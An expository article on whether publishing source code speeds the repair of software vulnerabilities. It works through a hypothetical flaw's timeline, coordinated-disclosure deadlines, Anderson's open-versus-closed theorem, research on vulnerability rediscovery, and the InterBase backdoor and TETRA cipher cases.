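# Does Open Access to Software Internals Speed the Correction of Flaws?

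## How flaws are found and repaired, and what openness could change

A vulnerability is a mistake in a computer program that lets an attacker read private data, take over a machine or shut down a service. Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and edit, and convert it into a binary, the machine-readable program that users receive. Someone who has only the binary can partly reconstruct the source code, but not its original names and comments. Open source software, such as the Linux operating system and the Firefox browser, comes with source code that anyone may read, change and redistribute. With closed source software, such as Microsoft Windows, the producer (the company or project that controls the official version) keeps the source code private.

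Since the 1990s, programmers and security researchers have argued over whether publishing source code gets vulnerabilities corrected sooner. Supporters expect more readers to lead to quicker repairs. Critics answer that attackers can read the code too, or that hardly anyone reads it. Part of the difficulty is that correcting a flaw involves several jobs done by different people, and access to the source might speed up one job without speeding up the others.

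### One flaw, six steps

Parcel is a hypothetical open-source program that unpacks compressed files. Volunteers develop it, and a few of them, the maintainers, decide what enters the official version. A hospital uses Parcel to open scans from other clinics. Parcel has a flaw, and so does its hypothetical closed-source twin, which a company sells.

A developer introduces the flaw on 3 March 2021 while adding a feature. The new code reads a number from each file that states how much data follows, and copies that much data into a block of memory without checking that it fits. An attacker who writes a false number into a file can overwrite the neighbouring memory and, with some skill, make the machine run commands of his choosing. The cause here is carelessness, but Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, notes that developers may also plant a flaw to sell it or to harm their employer.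 Hoepman and Jacobs (2008), in *Increased security through open source*, think a developer like this one would take more care if strangers could read the code, because programmers lose respect when others see sloppy work. Volunteer projects face the added risk that an impostor will offer them bad code. In November 2003 Linux developers caught a back door, a deliberate hidden way in, inside what looked like a harmless error check. That risk comes from accepting strangers' code, which a project can refuse to do while still publishing everything it writes.

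On 10 June 2025, a security researcher notices the missing check. She could have found it by reading the source, by feeding Parcel malformed files until it crashed, or by studying the binary with a disassembler, a tool that turns machine code into a list of elementary instructions. Only the first method requires the source, so publication adds one way of searching to others that also work on closed programs. Hoepman and Jacobs concede that attackers with such tools find flaws in closed software relatively quickly. An attacker could just as well have found this flaw and would have kept quiet about it.

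On 12 June the researcher sends the maintainers a private report. Because she has the source, she can name the faulty line and attach a suggested patch, a software change that removes the flaw. Someone who finds the same flaw in the closed twin can send a file that crashes the program, but the company's engineers then have to trace the cause. Access to the source may therefore save days at this step, though it doesn't ensure that anyone responds to the report.

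Before the repair, somebody has to check that the flaw is real and rank it against other work. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, which has handled such reports since 1988, lists this as a separate phase. Then someone writes and tests the patch, and on 7 July a maintainer adds it to Parcel's public code repository. Anyone could have written that patch, including the hospital's own programmers. A skilled outsider can also patch closed software by altering the binary, but this is far harder, and Hoepman and Jacobs overstate the difficulty when they hold that only the producer can release a patch. The producer may also have little wish to fix the flaw. Schryen points out that leaving it alone can make economic sense for a company when its customers bear most of the damage and its competitors behave the same way.

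The maintainers release a new version of Parcel on 21 July, with a public notice about the flaw. By then the repair has been in the public repository for two weeks, where an attacker could read it and work out what flaw it fixes. Ressler (2023), in *Mind the patch gap*, warned developers of Google's Chrome browser about this risk and told them not to bother disguising their changes, because attackers would see through it. The company behind the closed twin keeps its patch in house until release day, so attackers can't compare the new binary with the old one before then. At this step, openness may well leave defenders with less time.

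Users decide when to install the update. A careful one does so on 23 July, while the hospital, which first tests every update in case it breaks something, waits until 30 September. A hospital with good programmers could have applied the patch on 7 July and built its own copy, but most users don't have such staff, so access to the source changes little for them. If a scanner manufacturer has built Parcel into its machines, its customers must also wait for the manufacturer to adopt the repair and ship it. Willis (2025), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, calls this earlier delay the "upstream patch gap".

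### Measuring the delay

Three measures recur in the research on repair speed, and each covers a different stretch of Parcel's history.

| Measure | From | To | Length for Parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, ending at discovery | introduction, 3 March 2021 | discovery, 10 June 2025 | about 4 years 3 months |
| Lifetime, ending at repair | introduction, 3 March 2021 | repair, 7 July 2025 | about 4 years 4 months |
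| Time to patch | report, 12 June 2025 | release, 21 July 2025 | 39 days |
| Patch gap, for the hospital | repair publicly visible, 7 July 2025 | installation, 30 September 2025 | 85 days |

A flaw's lifetime mostly reflects how long it went unnoticed, and researchers can compute it only for flaws that somebody eventually found. Time to patch reflects how quickly the producer fixes a flaw once it knows about it. A project could do very well on one measure and badly on the other, so nobody can check the claim that "open source gets fixed faster" until someone specifies which measure is meant.

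People use the term "patch gap" differently. Ressler ends it when the repaired version ships, which gives Parcel 14 days. Many others, as Willis notes, measure it from release to installation, which gives the hospital 71. The broader reading in the table runs from when the repair becomes publicly visible until the user has it, which better suits a comparison of open and closed programs. If the closed twin had followed the same dates, its repair would have become visible only on 21 July, and the hospital's gap would have been 71 days instead of 85.

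### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

The researcher who wrote privately to Parcel's maintainers was following coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the producer first and publishes after a repair or an agreed deadline. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* describes the wider process as gathering information from finders, sharing it among the parties concerned, and then disclosing the flaw and its remedy. The deadline exists because a producer could otherwise delay acting on a report indefinitely.

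Producers were long given 90 days, as a rule, to repair a flaw before its details were published. From 2021 Project Zero gave them up to 90 days and, if they repaired the flaw in that time, another 30 for users to install the patch. It dropped the extra 30 days in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team will publish details on day 90 whether or not the flaw is repaired, then on day 60 from 2 February 2027 and on day 30 from 3 January 2028. Its main reason is that AI language models make an attacker more likely to find the same flaw during the period of secrecy, and also shorten the work of turning a patch into an attack. Producers objected that a sudden switch would reveal unrepaired flaws to attackers. With Parcel, for example, a 30-day deadline would have made the details public on 12 July, nine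 days before the release.

Others have also shortened their disclosure deadlines. Anthropic, an AI company whose models search for vulnerabilities, will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest in reports it makes from January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. GNOME, a project that makes a desktop for Linux, cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for reports from August 2026. Michael Catanzaro, who tracks its vulnerabilities, said in Help Net Security's *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure window* (2026) that maintainers tended either to fix a flaw within a few weeks or to leave it until the deadline. The Linux kernel project immediately discloses any report that looks AI-generated, reasoning that attackers probably already know about the flaw.

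This complicates comparisons of repair times. A finder's deadline puts pressure on producers of both open and closed software, so a short time to patch may be due more to that deadline than to anyone's access to the code.

### The rival claims

The oldest argument for openness concerns ciphers. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six principles for military cipher systems, including that a system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. The modern version, given in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that security must depend only on the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. After a theft, a key is easier to change than a whole design.

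It is less clear how far this applies to source code. Assuming that the enemy knows a system is not quite the same as publishing it. Parcel's flaw is also in the implementation, not the design, which is sound. Hoepman and Jacobs observe that design and implementation hardly differed in Kerckhoffs's day, whereas a modern program is hard to get completely right even from a good design. They still extend his principle to source code, but admit that academics disagree about this.

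Opponents of publishing source code say that it helps attackers find flaws. An attacker needs only one vulnerability, while the defender has to close all of them, and attackers have a strong motive to read the code. Hoepman and Jacobs, who set out this case in order to answer it, distinguish a program's security (how many flaws it has, and how bad they are) from its exposure (how likely a successful attack is). Publishing the source adds no flaws, so it doesn't change security. Exposure probably rises at first, because the existing flaws are easier to see. They expect quick repairs to lower it again, but that depends on the speed of the later steps. Anderson argued in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. Theo de Raadt, who leads the open-source operating system OpenBSD, maintained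 in eWeek's *Does Openness Help or Hurt?* that most sophisticated attackers do not bother reading the source.

The best-known claim on the other side comes from Eric Raymond, a programmer who studied how Linux developed. "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," he wrote in *Release Early, Release Often*. In a longer, more careful version, he wrote that with a large enough base of testers and co-developers, almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix will be obvious to someone. More users help because each one strains the program in a slightly different way and brings different tools to the problem, and because people hunting for bugs need little coordination with one another. Raymond amended an earlier wording after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, objected that the person who finds a problem is often not the person who understands it, and that finding it is the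 harder part. Raymond still thought that both parts tended to go fast.

Raymond was writing about bugs in general, however, and a vulnerability is harder to notice than an ordinary bug, which users discover when the program crashes. Parcel unpacks harmless files correctly for four years, so its thousands of users see no sign of a problem, and someone has to look for the flaw deliberately.

In 2000, Elias Levy, who moderated the vulnerability mailing list Bugtraq, asked of open source software, "Sure, the source code is available. But is anyone reading it?" He accepted that open source could be more secure than closed software, but not that publishing the code was enough to make it so. In SecurityFocus' *Wide Open Source*, he pointed to flaws in open programs that defenders learned of only after attackers had used them. He also described Gauntlet, a firewall (a program that filters network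 traffic) whose producer, Trusted Information Systems, gave its customers the source code and expected them to check it. Very few sent anything back. Steve Lipner of Microsoft made a similar point in eWeek, adding that his company paid competent people to review its code. Lipner had a closed product to defend, but paid review is a real alternative to volunteer readers.

### Four things that "open" can mean

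Perens, in *Open Source Critique Criticized*, replied to Levy that Gauntlet had never been open source. Customers could look at the code, but the producer kept the exclusive right to sell the program, so anyone who repaired it would in effect have been an unpaid employee. This reply addresses Levy's example better than his question, because giving people a reason to read code doesn't ensure that anyone will. Still, Perens recognized that seeing code is different from having rights over it, and two further distinctions also matter for repair.

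Seeing the internals helps people find a flaw and report it precisely. Permission to change them lets an outsider write the repair lawfully. Installing the changed version must also be technically possible, whatever the licence permits. A manufacturer can publish all of a router's software and still build the router to run only software that carries the manufacturer's digital signature, which prevents the owner from installing their own repair. Hoepman and Jacobs count software as open only if users can rebuild it and have the tools to do so, and they leave aside embedded devices, whose software users often cannot easily patch. Finally, users need to be able to send the changed version to others. Some licences let users see the source but forbid passing on modified copies. Under such a licence, the hospital could repair its own Parcel, but every clinic it deals with would have to do the work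 again.

Even an outsider with all four has no say over the official version. Parcel's maintainers can reject the hospital's patch. The hospital may then publish its own patched version, but anyone who stays with the official one must keep waiting for a fix.

### Models and their weights

An AI model such as those behind ChatGPT is software too, but its source code determines rather little of what it does. The code converts a user's text into numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers, called weights, through multiplication and addition, and converts the result into the next fragment of text. During training, a computer adjusts the weights in small steps over an enormous number of examples until the outputs come closer to what the developers want, and the finished weights determine how the model behaves. A company can publish the file of weights or keep it private. If it keeps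 the file private, it can still sell use of the model by running it on its own machines. Customers then send text and receive answers over the internet, but never receive the weights. Users of a closed-source program, by contrast, usually receive a binary, which they can at least take apart.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while outsiders can use a withheld-weight model only through the producer's service. Outsiders who can only send inputs and read outputs have query access. Internal access means access to the weights, the model's internal activity as it runs, the training data or the records of the model's development. Seeing the weights helps a reader less than seeing source code, because the weights are a list of several billion numbers, with no equivalent of the line in Parcel where the researcher could see that the check was missing.

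## Ross Anderson's argument that open and closed systems are equally secure

Publishing source code makes flaws easier to find, both for people who want to repair them and for people who want to exploit them. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, concluded that under ideal conditions these two effects cancel, so an attacker needs just as long to break into a program whether or not its source is public. When he restated this theorem in 2005, he stressed that, contrary to what some readers had concluded, it did not mean that real open and closed programs are equally secure. He said its use was to direct attention to the ways real programs depart from the ideal.

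### The derivation

Anderson started from reliability growth theory, which engineers use to predict how often a program will fail after a given amount of testing. Suppose a program has many flaws and each test tries one random input. Flaw i has a probability E_i of appearing in any one test, so its chance of remaining undetected after t tests is about e^(−E_i t). For a flaw that appears on average once in 1,000 tests, that chance is 37% after 1,000 tests and below 1% after 5,000.

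A flaw can cause a failure in the next test only if it is still there, so it adds E_i × e^(−E_i t) to the failure rate. (Anderson's main text leaves out the first factor, but his appendix has it.) Summing over all the flaws gives:

failure rate = Σ E_i e^(−E_i t) ≈ K/t

The approximation holds because obvious flaws, with E_i far above 1/t, are almost certainly gone by then, while very obscure ones, with E_i far below 1/t, nearly all remain but hardly ever cause a failure. Most failures therefore come from flaws with E_i near 1/t, each of which can add at most about 0.37/t. Anderson argues in an appendix that after long testing the density of flaws with rate ε is roughly K/ε, so about as many flaws appear once in 1,000 to 10,000 tests as once in 10,000 to 100,000. The integral of ε × (K/ε) × e^(−εt) over all rates is then K/t, where K is lower for better original code.

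Now suppose that the producer withholds the source, and that this makes every flaw λ times harder to find. Each E_i becomes E_i/λ, and the sum becomes:

failure rate = Σ (E_i/λ) e^(−E_i t/λ) ≈ (1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

In a closed system, t hours of testing accomplish only as much as t/λ hours would with the source open, which leaves more flaws in the program. Attackers also search λ times more slowly, so the two effects cancel. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems, though AI tools that reconstruct source code from binaries may be lowering it.

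With K = 5, t = 10,000 hours and λ = 4, an open program fails at a rate of 5/10,000, or once per 2,000 hours. Testers of the closed version do the equivalent of 2,500 hours of work. An attacker who had the source could then find a flaw in 500 hours on average, but without it he needs four times as long, which is 2,000 hours again. The result changes if only one side has the source:

| Who has the source | Testers' effective hours | Attacker's average time to find a flaw |
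|---|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 10,000 | 2,000 hours |
| Neither | 2,500 | 2,000 hours |
| Testers only | 10,000 | 8,000 hours |
| Attackers only | 2,500 | 500 hours |

The third row describes the best case for closed software, in which a company pays its own staff to read the code and shows it to nobody else. The last row describes a closed program whose source code has been stolen.

Anderson doubted that this advantage would last. Dozens of employees may test a large commercial product for months, but tens of thousands of outsiders then try it without the source and soon put in far more hours than the employees did. Suppose employees spend 10,000 hours with the source and outsiders spend a million hours without it. The outsiders' work is worth 250,000 hours with the source, so the total is 260,000, and an attacker without the source needs 208,000 hours to find a flaw. If everyone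 had the source, he would need 202,000, so the fourfold advantage has shrunk to 3%. This result depends on the outsiders reporting what they find, and a company whose own staff did most of the effective searching would keep most of its advantage.

In the model, openness speeds up the discovery of flaws, although people sometimes read the theorem as saying that it doesn't. Testers find a given flaw λ times sooner if they have the source, and in the example above they remove about seven more flaws from the open program than from the closed one (5 × ln 4). But the theorem is about how often attackers succeed, and users are no safer because attackers can find the remaining flaws faster too.

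### What the theorem assumes

Anderson assumes that a program has enough flaws for averages to be meaningful, that the flaws are independent of one another, and that people find them at random. He also assumes that the producer fixes each flaw as soon as someone finds it, without introducing new ones.

Assuming instant repair simplifies the mathematics, but it removes most of what the dispute over repair speed is about. It sets both the time to patch and the patch gap to zero, so a company that takes six months to release a patch gets the same result as a group of volunteers who take a day. The theorem therefore covers only the finding of flaws and can't be used to determine who repairs them faster.

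Anderson also assumes that the open and closed programs have the same number of testing hours, t, and the same K. Raymond's claim about eyeballs was largely that openness attracts more people to the work, which would raise t. If openness doubled the testing, the failure rate would halve. Anderson accepts that users of open programs might report problems more diligently, and that programmers might write better code when others will read it.

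Anderson tried to gauge the net effect from published counts. Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so he reasoned that it should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable. He inferred that better code or more effective testing compensated for Linux's smaller number of users. His own formula doesn't support this inference, because ten times as many users means ten times as many testing hours each year at a tenth of the failure rate per hour, which yields the same number of reports. The model predicts equal counts for any two systems of the same age with the same K.

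In 2002 and again in 2005, Anderson suggested a better comparison, between open and closed versions that had split from the same program. Both versions would inherit the same flaws, so the quality of the original code couldn't explain a later difference between them. The number of people testing each version still could, so researchers would have to measure that separately.

### Where the symmetry breaks

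The formula K/t describes a program after long testing, and it may not hold for a while after a researcher publishes a new kind of attack. An attacker can search the Linux source for places where the attack might work, whereas for Windows he has to construct test cases. Linux's defenders can make the same search, so the outcome depends on whether they can repair the flaw and get the patch to users before an attack is ready. Anderson had reason to think that patches are often installed too late. He cites a finding that IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them, and notes that many customers reasonably put off installing patches that might break something. Most network attacks at the time used flaws for which patches already existed.

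The early life of a program is another such period. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010) looked at open and closed programs from release until the fourth disclosed vulnerability and found that circumstances outside the software affected the rate of discovery much more than its quality did. K, at least, seems to explain little during this phase.

Flaws may also be correlated, so that finding one helps people find others. Many of the vulnerabilities reported around 2005 were overflows like the one in Parcel. Attackers benefited first, because one test program could send oversized inputs to many targets. Later, defenders built tools that caught or blocked overflows in general. Anderson's more worrying example is the processors that banks used to protect cash machine PINs. Hardly anyone outside the industry examined them for some 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late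 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had kept away both attackers and the people who might have exposed the weaknesses earlier.

Producers' incentives affect the repair step most directly. Anderson reports that producers of security products often kept quiet about flaws and released patches only when television coverage or something similar forced them to. His team once gave a producer nine months' notice before publication, and the company spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. He adds that the US government preferred to hear about some flaws first so that its agencies could exploit them for a while. A company might also rationally keep its source closed because testers who have it find more flaws, which the company's staff then have to fix. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* separates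 the security motive for secrecy from the competitive one, since a company may keep code private to stay ahead of rivals even where publication would make customers safer.

The most serious departure from the ideal concerns rare flaws. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each with a mean time to failure of a billion hours. Together they cause a failure about every 1,000 hours, so an attacker, who can use any flaw, needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender has to find that same flaw, but a million hours of work will uncover only about 1,000 flaws, and the chance that the attacker's is among them is roughly one in a thousand.

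In this case λ no longer cancels. If secrecy makes flaws four times harder to find, the attacker needs 4,000 hours instead of 1,000. The defender finds 250 flaws instead of 1,000, but this hardly matters when a million remain. Anderson's equivalence holds only if testing has removed a substantial share of the flaws that attackers would otherwise find. When testing removes only a small share, withholding the source slows attackers and does little harm to defenders.

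### Does finding flaws help at all?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla argued that the supply of flaws might be close to inexhaustible. If so, looking for flaws to repair could do more harm than good.

His argument compares two choices. If a researcher reports a flaw, the producer releases a patch and a notice, attackers learn of the flaw, and they attack users who haven't yet installed the patch. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If she says nothing, there is no cost unless somebody else finds the flaw. Should an attacker find it, he will exploit it privately for a time, at a cost of C_priv, before it becomes public and C_pub follows anyway. With p as the probability of rediscovery, reporting reduces the expected damage only if:

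p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If private attacks do as much damage as public ones, p has to exceed 50%. If they do a tenth as much, which is closer to what Rescorla expected, p has to exceed 91%. He deliberately assumed that attackers would make every rediscovery, which favours reporting.

To estimate p, he asked whether people find fewer flaws as a program ages. He took four operating systems from a public database, two closed (Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1) and two open (FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0), and found no statistically clear decline in any of them. Using all 1,391 usable flaws in his data, and ignoring biases that exaggerated the decline, he still got a half-life of years, about 2.5 in one passage of the paper and 3.5 in another. He acknowledged that the data were rough, and he couldn't measure how hard people were looking. If more people search each year, the rate of discovery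 can hold steady even as fewer flaws remain.

In a footnote, Rescorla wrote that the calculation changes if a producer can fix a flaw without disclosing it. He thought this was generally impossible for open source but perhaps possible for closed source, where the producer could hide the fix in a routine update. He wasn't sure this would work, because of persistent rumours that attackers took patches apart to see what they fixed.

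The weak point is the assumption that people find flaws more or less at random. A critic on a mailing list objected that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same flaws he did. Rescorla replied that rediscovery was an open question and had been studied too little. A year later, Ozment (2005) supplied some evidence in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. He checked Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 for flaws that the credited people had found independently. Of 182 flaws with credited finders, at least 14, or 7.7%, had two or three independent finders. The true figure is probably higher, since Microsoft didn't always credit later reporters and a second finder counted only if she reported the flaw before the patch came out, usually within a few months.

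Ozment suggests several reasons for the overlap. Researchers use similar tools, the security-critical part of a program may be small, and a newly discovered type of flaw prompts researchers to look for more examples. Between August and October 2004, for instance, researchers published 22 vulnerabilities in software libraries that process images. In his dissertation, Ozment tested the independence assumption on the OpenBSD operating system and found that some types of discovery depended on one another, which counts against Anderson's model as well as Rescorla's.

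OpenBSD also provides some evidence that flaws do run out. Ozment traced 39 vulnerabilities in version 2.2 over 30 months, using the public record of changes to date each one. Two of the ten statistical models he tried fitted the data, and they implied that only about 4 or 11 flaws remained. His later work with more data still found a decline, but a later and slower one. He chose OpenBSD because its developers audit their code unusually thoroughly, which makes it a favourable case.

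Ozment refutes the idea that rediscovery is rare enough to ignore, but under Rescorla's inequality his 7.7% would make reporting worthwhile only if private attacks did 12 times as much damage as public ones. The relevant probability, though, covers the whole time a flaw would stay unreported, which may be years. Later estimates vary. According to CyberScoop, Herr and colleagues put rediscovery at 15–20% a year in the first version of a paper they later revised as the Belfer Center's *Taking Stock* (2017), while a study by the research organisation RAND found under 6%. At a steady 20% a year, a flaw left unreported for three years would have about an even chance of rediscovery, and reporting it would be worthwhile if private attacks did roughly as much damage as public ones.

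These studies mostly count people who reported the flaw, not attackers who found it. This matters because, as *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) points out, a report's value depends on whether an attacker would have exploited the flaw before another honest finder reported it. Ozment's evidence makes it plausible that attackers find the same flaws as researchers, but doesn't measure how often they do.

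### When secrecy helps a defender

Rescorla and Ozment disagree about whether attackers would have found a flaw anyway. Peter Swire, a law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, asked more generally how much attackers learn if defenders keep quiet about their defences.

Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves, which may well stop the first trespasser. If he survives, or his friends see him fall, the next trespasser walks around it. The owner can restore the surprise by digging new pits and filling in old ones between attacks. A hidden camera, by contrast, can record many intruders without any of them learning where it is. Secrecy therefore lasts longest where attacks are few, each attack reveals little, and attackers can't tell one another what they have learned.

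Mass-market software is more like the pit. Anyone can buy a copy of Parcel's closed twin and attack it at home thousands of times without the company noticing. Whatever they learn works against every other copy, and they can post it online. The hospital's network is harder to practise on because there is only one, and failed attempts may set off an alarm. Secrecy therefore makes more sense for the network's layout than for the source code of a widely sold program, although keeping the source secret still gains the company some time, which λ represents.

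*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) compares how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders, and distinguishes four cases. In the open-source case, disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, while the reverse is true in the military case. "Information sharing" covers disclosures that help both sides substantially, and "public domain" covers those that help neither much. Shostack + Friends' review, *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), praised the paper but called the model only "semi-mathematical", since it ranks the effects as high or low without quantifying them.

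An army can tell its own soldiers where the pits are and order them to walk around them. In Anderson's terms, this is the 8,000-hour row of the table, where the defenders have the source and the attackers don't. But a software producer with many unknown customers can't tell only the honest ones about a flaw, and it usually can't order any of them to install the patch. Swire thinks disclosure helps defenders most under these conditions, because a public notice may be the only way to reach everyone who needs to act.

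## InterBase and TETRA: flaws found once outsiders saw the internals

Anderson wanted researchers to compare open and closed versions of the same program. The database InterBase allows a rough comparison, since its producer, Borland, sold it for years as closed software and then published the source code. Within five months, an outside programmer found a secret account that had been in every copy since 1994. TETRA, a radio standard that police forces in more than 100 countries use, seems similar, except that researchers had to extract its secret encryption algorithms from a radio before they could study them.

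### InterBase

From version 4, released in 1994, InterBase stored its users' names and passwords in a database. The program had to open that database to check a user, but it could open a database only for a user it had already checked. Schneier (2001), in *Back Door Security Threat in Interbase Teaches Broader Lessons*, explains that Borland's engineers solved this by writing a fixed user name and password into the program. Anyone with that name and password could change any InterBase database they could reach. CERT/CC's *Interbase Server Contains Compiled-in Back Door Account* (2001) warned that customers could neither change the password nor delete the account. InterBase's customers included Boeing, Nokia and the Boston Stock Exchange, according to Shankland (2001), in *Security hole found in Borland database*.

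Borland published the source of InterBase 6 on 25 July 2000. Its own project didn't admit outside developers, so on 31 July a group of them started a separate version called Firebird, according to the chronology *Interbase roadmap*. On 18 December, 146 days after publication, Firebird programmer Frank Schlottmann-Gödde came across the backdoor account. He "stumbled into the code", according to Starkey (2001) in *The Borland Back Door*. Jim Starkey had created InterBase but left in 1991, before Borland added the account. The source also contained an undocumented function that could delete a database while the server was running, which Borland's testers had asked for in 1994.

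Schlottmann-Gödde told only a small mailing list of Firebird administrators about the back door. The group wanted to keep it secret until they had a fix, because Starkey estimated that any programmer who heard about it could find it in the source in about five minutes. They also tried to get the source off the internet, but SourceForge, which hosted it, refused to block access even temporarily. Hundreds or thousands of people may already have had copies.

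The repair was quick, with the repaired Firebird files dated 27 December, nine days after the discovery (jpluimers, 2025, *25 years ago, around this period, the InterBase 6 / Firebird 1*). Many customers still ran the older, closed versions, so Starkey wrote a program that overwrote the account's name and password in the binary with random bytes. Cognos, a former InterBase reseller, tested it on types of computer that Starkey didn't have. Starkey kept the program's source private to slow down less capable attackers, and offered it only to people who sent a formal purchase order on company letterhead.

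CERT/CC lists 23 December as the date Borland was notified. Starkey complained that no Borland official ever returned his calls, and that the company ordered its employees not to talk to him or to his wife, Ann Harrison, who ran a firm supporting InterBase users. Harrison announced the flaw on a mailing list late on 9 January 2001, US time, and CERT/CC published its advisory on 10 January, 23 days after the discovery. Borland released patches by 11 January, at most 19 days after being notified. The Firebird developers finished their fix sooner, but users got both fixes at about the same time because everyone was working towards a coordinated announcement.

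Outsiders could inspect Firebird's repair but not Borland's. In a second post on 10 January, Starkey wrote that Borland hadn't told CERT/CC what it had changed, and that people should treat its new binaries as suspect until a reputable third party had checked them. Stuntz (2001) objected in *Borland posted new versions and patch software at their website* that the company referred to a single "security issue" without explaining which of the two problems it had fixed. Borland warned customers that installing anyone else's patch would void their warranty.

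Getting the patches installed was harder. Schneier reported that people were scanning the internet for vulnerable databases within days of the announcement, and he expected many systems to stay vulnerable for years. FreeBSD (2001), an operating system project that distributed its own InterBase package, didn't warn its users until 12 March, and its warning still listed no update from the producer.

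### TETRA

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued the TETRA radio standard in 1995. Police, emergency services, ports, railways and electricity companies use it. Most of the standard is public, but ETSI kept the encryption algorithms secret. It gave them only to approved parties, chiefly radio manufacturers, who had to sign a confidentiality agreement and protect their products against reverse engineering. There were four ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4. TEA1 was for general use, European emergency services used TEA2, emergency services elsewhere used TEA3, and TEA4 was hardly used.

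Three researchers at the Dutch security company Midnight Blue began work on 1 January 2021. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) describes how they bought an ordinary Motorola radio, used flaws in its software to get past its protections, and recovered TEA1, TEA2, TEA3 and the algorithms that radios use to identify themselves to a network. They contacted the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre on 14 December 2021. In less than a year, they had recovered algorithms kept secret for more than two decades and found serious weaknesses in how TETRA used them.

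Midnight Blue reported five flaws and rated two of them critical. Manufacturers could address three with new firmware, the software built into a radio.

| Flaw | Rating | Remedy offered in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker with a transmitter can decrypt messages | Critical | Firmware update, frequent key changes |
| TEA1 has a deliberate weakness | Critical | None for the cipher; add end-to-end encryption |
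| An attacker can alter messages | High | Firmware update, frequent key changes |
| An attacker can identify and track radios | High | Eventual move to a new authentication system |
| An attacker can interfere with the setting of keys | Low | Firmware update |

TEA1 nominally has an 80-bit key, but GCVE's *Intentionally weakened effective strength in TETRA TEA1* (2023) records that the cipher compresses it to 32 bits before use. An attacker therefore has to try about 4 billion keys instead of about 10^24, which takes minutes on a home computer. Midnight Blue attributes such weakening mostly to the export controls of the time. An update can't easily restore the full key, because both ends of a conversation must use the same cipher, and TEA1 with its full key would in effect be a different one. Midnight Blue advised users to treat TEA1 traffic as unencrypted unless they added end-to-end encryption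 on top.

The public first learned of the flaws on 24 July 2023, more than 19 months after the first report, and the technical details followed on 9 August. Dutch guidelines allow six months for flaws in hardware and embedded systems. Midnight Blue said it needed longer because the systems were sensitive, the problems were complicated and the affected organisations were hard to find. It published partly to reach the organisations it couldn't identify. Swire expected disclosure to help defenders most in that situation.

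ETSI at first pushed back against the findings, according to Dark Reading. But in October 2023 its TETRA committee agreed unanimously to publish all the algorithms that protect traffic over the air. ETSI (2023) accepted in its announcement that scrutiny of public algorithms lets people find and deal with flaws before wide deployment. Midnight Blue had already released several of the algorithms, so the decision mainly added TEA4, three new ciphers and the newer authentication system. ETSI (2022) had announced the three new ciphers nine months after receiving the private report, but said they were meant to protect against future attacks, including from quantum computers.

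In 2025 the same team published six more flaws. They had reverse-engineered a widely used form of the end-to-end encryption recommended in their advice to TEA1's users two years earlier. ETSI's decision to publish didn't cover this layer, and outsiders could usually see its design only under strict confidentiality agreements, as Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* notes. One version's 128-bit key had an effective length of 56 bits, according to iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms*. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired ETSI's TETRA committee, responded in heise online's *Digital public authority radio* that suppliers and customers choose the algorithm and key between themselves and ETSI has no influence over the choice.

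According to The Stack, Midnight Blue also concluded that ETSI's 2023 fix for the critical decryption flaw failed to prevent the attack. Manufacturers had already shipped the fix in firmware updates, and users who installed them promptly were still exposed, though they probably believed they weren't. Anyone measuring time to patch would have counted this flaw as repaired.

### What the comparison can support

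The backdoor account in InterBase went six years without public discovery while the source was closed, then was found less than five months after it opened, but this contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that people with the source would have taken 20 months on average to notice the account and people without it 80 months, a λ of 4 in Anderson's model. The account would then have had a 41% chance of going unnoticed for six years and a 22% chance of being found in the next five months. The chance of both is about one in eleven. The dates therefore suggest that access to the source sped discovery more than fourfold, but a single case can't rule out a factor of four, especially a case people remember because of how it turned out.

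Publication also brought in programmers who had to understand the code to build their own product from it, whereas the calculation assumes that equally many people were looking before and after. Borland had released the code without documentation or basic tests. Gauntlet's customers, who had no right to make a rival version, had reported hardly anything. Firebird's developers may therefore have found InterBase's backdoor account partly because the licence gave them a reason to read the code.

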